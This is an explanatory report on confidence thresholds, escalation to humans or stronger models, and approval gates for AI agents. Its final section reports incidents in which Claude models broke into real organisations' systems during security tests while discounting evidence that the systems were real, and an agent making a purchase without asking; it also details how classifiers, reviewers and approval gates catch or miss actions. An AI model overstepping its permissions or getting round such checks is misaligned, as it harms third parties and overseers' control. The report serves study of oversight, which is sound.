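The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse than a reading a wrong all-clear would have to be to justify a given cut-off. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, the examinations ranked between the 70th and 80th percentiles included 306 cancers, or 3.0 per 1,000. A programme that reads these examinations but not the lowest 70% is treating a wrong all-clear as at least 330 times as bad as a reading (1,000 divided by 3.0). Between the 50th and 70th percentiles, the rate was 1.8 per 1,000, so leaving those examinations unread makes sense only if a wrong all-clear is less than about 550 times as bad as a reading.

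These figures assume that every missed cancer is equally harmful, that reading does no harm, and that a reader would find every cancer present. The last assumption is far from true, because two radiologists had found only 93 of the 306 cancers. If only those 93 are counted, the implied ratio is at least 1,100. At the German radiologists' pace of 39 seconds per tagged examination, 1,100 double readings take about 24 hours, and the false alarms they cause are a further harm. Hovda and colleagues picked round percentages and did not weigh missed cancers against the work and harm of reading, so the ratio is only what the cut-off would imply if a programme adopted it.

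### The same confidence with different stakes

A single confidence cut-off can work in screening because a wrong all-clear always does the same kind of harm. An agent's mistakes vary far more. Suppose a wrong edit to a draft is twice as bad as interrupting the user with a question, because someone has to undo it, and wrongly deleting the only copy of a database is 1,000 times as bad. The agent is 95% confident about both actions. On average, acting without asking would then be a tenth as bad as a question for the edit and 50 times as bad for the deletion, so the agent should make the edit and ask about the deletion.

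If the agent faces 1,000 such edits and ten such deletions in a day, all at 95% confidence, a single threshold either lets everything through or stops everything:

| Rule | Average daily cost, in questions |
|---|---|
| Act on everything at 90% confidence or more | 600 |
| Ask about everything below 99.9% | 1,010 |
| Ask about edits below 50% and deletions below 99.9% | 110 |

Under the 90% rule, the agent would wrongly delete a database about once every two days. Under the 99.9% rule, someone would have to answer 1,000 questions about harmless edits, and might soon start approving the edits without looking.

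Yu and colleagues' software predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They treat a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. A prediction that the water is safe therefore needs at least 99% confidence to go unreviewed, while a prediction of danger needs only 67%. Some agent designs go further and require approval for irreversible actions at any level of confidence, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

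High thresholds also leave little room for error in the model's confidence. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a model which overstates its chances by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. At *R* = 10, overstating by one percentage point lowers the effective threshold from 90% to 89%, which hardly matters. At *R* = 1,000, the same error lowers it from 99.9% to 98.9%, and the agent then accepts a risk 11 times as high as it should.

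The salmon study shows how hard it is to estimate risks this small. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model on six groups of warning signs to predict the software's errors. The model ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869), yet using it led to a higher loss, equivalent to 0.57 reviews a day against 0.42 for Chow's rule. To use the 1% limit, the model had to estimate very low risks from only 1,195 days of data, and it sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%.

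### How eight models behaved when nobody stated the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families. The main tasks were to predict whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether people would label Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint gave the model a known chance of being right, so the researchers could see how its behaviour changed with that chance.

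All the models asked less often as the accuracy in the hint rose, although several of the curves were uneven. The models differed greatly in how much accuracy they needed. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which it would ask half the time. Treating that point as the model's threshold gives the cost ratio in the last column:

| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half the time | Implied cost ratio |
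|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

On the fitted line, the last two models would ask more than half the time even if the hint made the prediction certain. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because in this part of the experiment the researchers did not tell the models how serious a mistake would be. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its agent would take far bigger risks. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

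The researchers then removed the hints and used how often each model asked to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was close on average (80% against 78%), but it was 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, since a model might ask more or less often without a hint for reasons other than its confidence.

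### Teaching a model the rule

Telling the models the costs helped, mainly when they could also reason before choosing. The next table shows how often two models made the right choice when a wrong action cost four times as much as asking. At that ratio, a model should act only if it is more than 75% confident that the action is right.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
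| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

These scores count a needless question and a reckless action as equal mistakes, so they don't show how much the remaining errors would cost.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B helped more. The researchers trained it on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by *R* and compared the result with 1. The trained model then chose correctly at least 98% of the time on all four tasks, including the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the hint, it chose correctly about 84% of the time on the two tasks the researchers checked. Its arithmetic was still right, but training had not taught it to estimate its own accuracy, so it used made-up figures, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most,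 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

Small models can also fail to act on their own estimates. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then presented the same evidence with the costs of each kind of mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Their probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 points once the costs were included, beyond what random variation would explain. Fine-tuning reduced both problems.

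The same experiment tested what happens when a cost is missing, as is common for agents. In half the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text, such as how long an intervention takes. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. The best results generally came from using one model to check for missing costs and another to decide.

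Larger models seem to apply the rule better, so their main remaining problem is overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve about half of its tasks. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

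### How well confidence predicts failure in coding

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUC |
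|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so these estimates barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. Recalibration brought GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates into line with its success rate on average. But with an AUC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would nearly all have to be close to 35%, so an agent using a 90% threshold would ask about almost every solution.

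Across all the methods the researchers tried, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A rule that sent only low-confidence work to a person would have missed these cases. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, lowered the share of such high estimates for failed tasks from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a small fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later step would drop the new information and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad solutions, so it did not help to tell them apart.

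Asking several models offered little protection either. Before any work began, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

These three models are about a year old, but newer ones are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on command-line tasks before starting. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' estimates fell less than their success rates did.

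Some numbers that look like confidence don't measure the chance of success. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, tested software that chose among 729 ways of setting up an agent, and recorded the probability the software gave to each choice. That probability averaged 0.0014, roughly one in 729, while the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. Applying any ordinary confidence threshold to it would have sent every task to a person.

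### Confidence during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models how confident they were after every step of a software task. The models' confidence generally did not become more accurate as they learned more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence usually fell as the work progressed, but it fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed.

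Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, followed five models through long web research tasks. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts eventually succeeded. No uncertainty measure had an average AUC above 0.60 at that point. By the end, the AUC of the agents' stated confidence had risen to 0.85. The researchers think this is because agents often switch to a different line of search, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. On the English-language web-browsing tasks, 87% of attempts included at least one such switch.

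Even at the end, many failures came with high confidence. A person who checked every answer with confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the failures. The averages in the study imply that roughly a third of the unchecked answers were wrong, although no more than a tenth should be wrong at 90% confidence or higher.

Confidence that becomes useful only at the end can still help with research, because the agent can discard a doubtful answer and start again, but it comes too late for an agent that has already deleted something. Success may be easier to predict on tasks that change files, though. On command-line tasks, three models had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, much better than the reviewers of finished code. This may be partly because those agents had run commands and seen the results, while the reviewers could only read. The tasks and models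 also differed.

### Gaps the agent does not notice

An agent can also be confident because it hasn't noticed that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing information from 300 programming and database tasks, leaving three to five gaps in each. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" didn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person, who gave the missing fact if the question was specific enough. An agent generally had to resolve every gap to pass.

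The four models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The pass rate exaggerates the problem, since missing one gap out of five is enough to fail, but the agents did miss most of the gaps. In the programming tasks, their questions covered 24% to 36% of the gaps. In the database tasks, coverage ranged from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. In both kinds of task, only about a quarter to just over half of the agents' questions addressed a real gap.

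Most of the gaps appeared only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task description. A single check for doubts before the agent starts would therefore miss most of the gaps. Training a smaller model with rewards for good questions improved its questions and its pass rate, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

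### Training confidence on how tasks turn out

Training can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state its chance of success at each step and scored these statements against the final outcome. The basic reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent earns the most, on average, by stating its true chance. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 95% earns 0.64.

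In a simulated household, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12. In tests on recorded attempts from three simulated environments, the AUC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But part of that ability came from the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output, which alone predicted success at least as well as its stated confidence in two of the three environments. The trained agent was also better at identifying tasks it tended to fail than at telling which attempt at a given task was going wrong. It might therefore learn to ask before every difficult deletion but still miss signs that a particular one was a mistake.

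A gap of 12 points is a large improvement for a small model, but a 99.9% threshold needs confidence accurate to a fraction of a point. That accuracy would also be slow to check. By the same calculation as for dismissed mammograms, an agent would need about 4,600 actions in a row at 99.9% confidence without a mistake to show with 99% certainty that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong.

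## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

An unsure agent can hand the case to a larger, more expensive model instead of a person. This saves human time, but it helps only if the smaller model is less confident when it is wrong and the larger model then gets those cases right. Two studies from September and October 2026 tested both conditions. One used JEV, which judges answers written by other models. The other introduced LEASH, which lets a small agent operate a computer until the agent seems likely to fail.

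### A cheap judge that keeps its confident verdicts

Developers often use language models to judge other models' work, for example by choosing the better of two answers. JEV, a judge model made by TypeSafe, returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and that GPT-6 cost 277 times as much.

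In their cascade, JEV judges each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and averages the probabilities. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict is used instead. The researchers used 96 pairs with known answers to find the lowest threshold that kept the cascade's accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's. They then tested that threshold, 0.9, on 1,610 other pairs.

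| Benchmark | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Pairs passed to GPT-6 | Share of JEV's errors passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 82% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 90% |

Across both benchmarks, JEV passed 31.5% of pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs it had judged wrongly. The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because JEV was right about some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. The cascade cost 27% as much as GPT-6 alone on RewardBench and 67% as much on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and JEV was less often confident.

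### The ceiling set by shared errors

The full JudgeBench set has 350 pairs. When each judge saw every pair once, their results overlapped like this:

| | GPT-6 right | GPT-6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JEV right | 266 | 9 |
| JEV wrong | 60 | 15 |

GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and got the other 15 wrong too. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two verdicts would get those 15 wrong, so the highest possible accuracy is 335 of 350, or 95.7%. GPT-6 was wrong on 20% of the pairs that JEV got wrong and on 3% of the rest. If their errors had been unrelated, the two judges would have shared only about five.

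JEV's confidence was below 0.9 for 66 of its 75 errors, so the gate would have passed those cases to GPT-6 and kept the other nine. The cascade would then have made six more errors than GPT-6 alone, which means GPT-6 would have judged at least six of the nine correctly. Averaging JEV's verdicts over both orders reduces the difference from six errors to three.

The ceiling also depends on the benchmark's answers being right. Members of the research team rechecked the 15 shared errors without seeing those answers. They agreed with the benchmark on four and with the judges on one, and found no clear winner in the other ten. If only those four count as errors, the ceiling is nearly 99%.

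Passing JEV's most confident verdicts to GPT-6 would have achieved very little. Across three benchmarks, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with full confidence, and the two models were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. About 50 of these verdicts disagreed with the benchmark, though many of the benchmark's answers are doubtful. In a sample from HaluEval, a benchmark of factual answers, the human check agreed with the judges on 24 of the 26 shared verdicts that the benchmark had counted as errors.

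In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had JEV grade essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, then took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. Three low-priced language models judged the same 84 cases and repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If their errors had been unrelated to JEV's, they would have repeated about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95%. Human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the errors are debatable. But the overlap was greatest among JEV's most confident verdicts, which are the ones a cascade keeps.

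In breast screening, too, escalation cannot correct an error that the reviewer shares. Both the AI and the radiologists had missed most of the cancers in Vara's 70% band in Norway, so sending those examinations to the same radiologists would not have helped. Some of these cancers were not visible on the mammogram, just as some of JEV's apparent errors come from faulty benchmark answers. A screening programme eventually learns about the others from the cancer registry. A company running a cascade may never learn about the errors its models share, because agreement between the models doesn't show whether their answer is right.

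### Where JEV's confidence was a poor guide

JEV's confidence separated its right and wrong verdicts well on RewardBench (AUC 0.88) and less well on JudgeBench (0.73). It was also less reliable when the worse answer was written more elaborately. On those pairs, 57 of JEV's 720 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong (7.9%), compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. Style barely affected GPT-6, and Li and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-6 would have corrected at least 15 of the 57 errors. A threshold of 0.99 would have closed the gap in error rates, but it would have sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

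On answers that had to follow exact formatting instructions, the AUC fell to 0.57. On general prose with no reference text to check against, it was 0.50, no better than guessing. JEV agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels on this prose, though its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56% and was even more confident, so passing these cases to it would hardly have helped.

A threshold can also fail because it was set on the wrong mix of cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same 96 pairs produced a threshold of 0.7. The cascade lost 4.8 percentage points of accuracy on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of those pairs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend labelling about 100 examples from each kind of work and requiring that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stay within two points. In a live test on 570 new pairs, this method produced thresholds of 0.95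 and 0.99, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. However, it sent 74% of the pairs to the stronger model and saved only a quarter of the fee.

### LEASH: handing over a task before or during the work

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, applied escalation to agents that operate a desktop computer. A small model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 can take over. LEASH doesn't ask the small model how confident it is. It reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes as it works, and compares them with hidden states recorded during earlier tasks. The uncertainty score is

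*u* = (distance to past successes)² − (distance to past failures)².

A state that looks more like past failures than past successes therefore gets a high score.

Before the task begins, LEASH scores the request together with the first screenshot. If the score is high, Claude Opus 5 handles the whole task. Otherwise, the small model starts the task and LEASH scores each of its actions. As soon as an action scores above a separate threshold, Claude Opus 5 takes over from the current screen for the rest of the task.

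The researchers set the thresholds to hand over a target share of tasks, 25% at the start and 50% overall. They set the initial threshold at the score that a quarter of past tasks exceeded. The check on actions then had to hand over a third of the remaining tasks, since (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3. A single high score during a task is enough for a handover, so they took the highest score from each remaining task and set the action threshold at the value that a third of those scores exceeded. On new tasks, the actual handover rate ranged from 43% to 64%. Unlike the cost rule, this method doesn't account for how much damage a mistake would do.

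The test used 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work such as changing the fonts in a presentation. For comparison, the researchers calculated what the success rate would have been if they had sent the same share of tasks, chosen at random, to Claude Opus 5.

| Small model | Alone | Random handover | LEASH | Tasks handed over by LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% |
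| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51% |

LEASH beat random handover by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. With Qwen3.5, it did about as well as Claude Opus 5 alone (72.9%) and cost 19% less.

Choosing the right tasks explains only part of that advantage. After a handover, the small model keeps monitoring, and a high score makes Claude Opus 5 reconsider its next action. Without this oversight, the success rate with Qwen3.5 was 67.9%, only about six percentage points above random handover. The versions with and without oversight also differed by five points on handed-over tasks where the oversight never intervened, so some of the overall difference between them may be due to chance.

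The check on actions seems to account for most of the improvement. Used alone with Qwen3.5, it reached 71.7%, compared with 59.9% for the initial check alone. But its scores predicted failure only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.58 for the two models tested. Most of the study's examples show agents that had visibly stalled. One kept clicking in a macro window that did not respond, until Claude Opus 5 took over at step 11 and changed the fonts with a script.

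### Failures that raise no alarm

If no score crosses a threshold, the small model keeps the task to the end, even if it is going wrong. Wang and colleagues' percentages for Qwen3.5 make it possible to work out how often this happened:

| Tasks | Number | LEASH succeeded | Claude Opus 5 alone succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 168 | 122 | 118 |
| Kept by the small model | 94 | 71 | 73 |

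LEASH failed on 69 tasks. These included 23 of the 94 tasks that raised no alarm and stayed with the small model, or about a quarter of them. Claude Opus 5 also planned the tasks and checked progress on the screen, but in that role it could only revise the plan. Handing all 94 tasks over to Claude Opus 5 would have changed the total very little, because it succeeded on 73 of them when working alone, compared with 71 for LEASH. At least two of the 23 failures were therefore recoverable, but the published figures don't show how many more were.

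In the other 46 failures, LEASH correctly flagged the task as risky and handed it over, but the stronger model also failed. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no rule using the same information before the task starts would catch more of the small model's failures at the same handover rate. But catching the most failures may not lead to the most completed tasks, because the large model may fail at the same ones. Suppose the small model has a 10% chance of repairing a damaged spreadsheet and the large one 15%, while their chances of installing a program are 40% and 90%. LEASH would hand over the spreadsheet first because the small model is more likely to fail at it. That would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, while handing over the installation would raise it by 50.

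### How often language models share errors

Shared errors are also common among models other than JEV and GPT-6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

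A majority vote does not correct errors that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge the same 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, three judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* provide as much evidence as 3 /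 (1 + 2*ρ*) independent judges, or about 1.4 here.

Errors overlapped much less between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07. That is encouraging for systems like LEASH, which pass cases from a small model to a leading one, but the overlap can be higher. The JudgeBench counts for JEV and GPT-6 give a correlation of about 0.27. The overlap also varies with the kind of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested older models on forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

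Adding a different model as a reviewer can catch more errors, but many are still missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one.

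### Did escalation catch the severe errors?

The JEV and LEASH results don't show whether this approach catches the errors that matter, because their benchmarks count every error equally. In OSWorld, a wrong font and a lost file would each count as one failed task. JEV's accuracy would be the same whether the 15% of errors it kept were all trivial or included the most harmful ones. LEASH also hands over only after the agent has carried out the small model's action that triggers the handover, which is soon enough to rescue a stalled task but too late to prevent a deletion.

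*From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, separated errors by severity. It found 150 passages in which at least one of four models had made a major error, and none in which all four had. This suggests that models may share severe errors less often than minor ones. But the researchers checked only the translations that an automatic measure flagged as unusual, so more than half of the translations of those 150 passages went unchecked.

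*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a simulated sales assistant in which a fast model made the pricing decisions it was confident about and passed the rest to a slower model that reasoned before answering. If the slower model was also unsure, the decision went to the salesperson. Fixed rules sent the most obvious risks to a manager. Beyond those, 49 decisions were risky because the profit margin would fall below the permitted minimum the next day. The system sent 11 of them to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. Some of the 15 may have been unforeseeable, because the margin depended on the next day's costs. Sending more decisions to the slower model would probably not have helped much, because when it judged 53 decisions that the fast model had kept in a smaller test, it chose the same option every time.

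## Escalation rules that also send confident actions to a person

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents and four models. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and no person took part during it.

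### What the models believed

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and its name nearly matched that of the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside machines as part of the exercise, and only briefly considered that they might belong to someone else.

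The models had seen plenty of evidence against these conclusions, including genuine security certificates and the addresses of real websites. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its run in isolation, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted about 1% that way. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was weighing the question. Both models could recognise the evidence but discounted it during the task. In July, Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment revised that view, describing recklessness about possible harm and reasoning biased towards whatever let the models continue.

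Anthropic discovered the incidents only because it searched for them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, a fourth incident, from January, was found in records the first search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

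### Would a confidence threshold have stopped them?

Nobody measured the models' confidence during the runs, so we can only infer it. The nearest evidence comes from replays, in which Anthropic cut off a recorded run and asked the model a question. In one replay, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered it to 2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. In another, Opus 4.7 reported being 95% sure that it had permission. When asked who had given that permission, it answered that the permission did not cover a real company's system.

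On these answers, an agent that asked a person only when its confidence fell below 90% would have gone ahead. A threshold based on the harm at stake might have stopped both models, because 95% confidence is enough only if a wrong action is at most 20 times as bad as asking a person, and breaking into a company is surely worse than that. But much would have depended on how and when the models were questioned. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 what kind of system it was dealing with, the model gave an average probability of 25% to a real company unrelated to the exercise, so even the 90% rule would have required it to ask. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. Almost none did by the time it carried the plan out, so a check just before the most harmful step would have come when the model was most certain.

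An escalation rule is useless unless the agent has a working way to escalate. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up after accidentally making its own task impossible, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. In replays of the research model's run, Anthropic added a way to give up without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down.

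### Approval whatever the confidence

One remedy is to list the actions that always need a person's approval. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the company's browser agent may hand control back to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, and it is designed to ask before sending messages. Google's *The new era of browsing* adds posting on social media to these actions. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. OpenAI offers custom rules and a separate pre-action check for its always-on personal agents, called dots (OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026)).

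The rule can also depend on the size of the action. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe an agent that proposes a credit for a dissatisfied customer. However confident the agent is, a person has to review any credit above one limit, and another reviewer joins above a second limit.

These gates are weak if the agent decides when they apply. In February 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator made a purchase without asking, although OpenAI had said it would confirm any significant or irreversible action. The company said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent sometimes failed to ask. Google still lists buying something without permission among the mistakes its browser agent might make.

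Coding agents have stricter rules. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the surrounding software blocks any command that needs wider access until a person approves it. This applies even when the agent fails to recognise a risk, though the agent can still do damage inside the sandbox.

### Approval fatigue

The problem with gates is the number of requests they produce. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone, often for something as routine as loading a web page.

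Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of such requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they seem to scrutinise a whole plan more closely than a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which avoids the requests altogether.

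Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

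The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own data might be more careful. Part of the decline may also have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly reached more requests, so they made up more of the later data. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, developers could do three times better than 13.6% and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

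Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just six of the 116 that the classifier missed. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that one reviewer missed were evidently harder for the other, as with cancers that both a radiologist and an AI overlook.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which works only if such requests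 are rare enough that people read them.

### A separate model as the first reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI each now use another model for most approvals, and that model evaluates actions independently of the agent's confidence. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
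|---|---|---|
| Actions that get a check | Most shell commands, web requests, outside tools, file changes outside the project | Actions that need approval to leave the sandbox or use certain tools |
| Actions that do not | Reading files, editing files inside the project | Anything already allowed inside the sandbox |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
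| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then manual approval | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

In the Scottish screening study, a person settled every disagreement between the readers and the AI. In OpenAI's system, the agent can try to resolve a refusal before asking the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three. However, the user learns nothing about the 713 approvals unless something later goes wrong.

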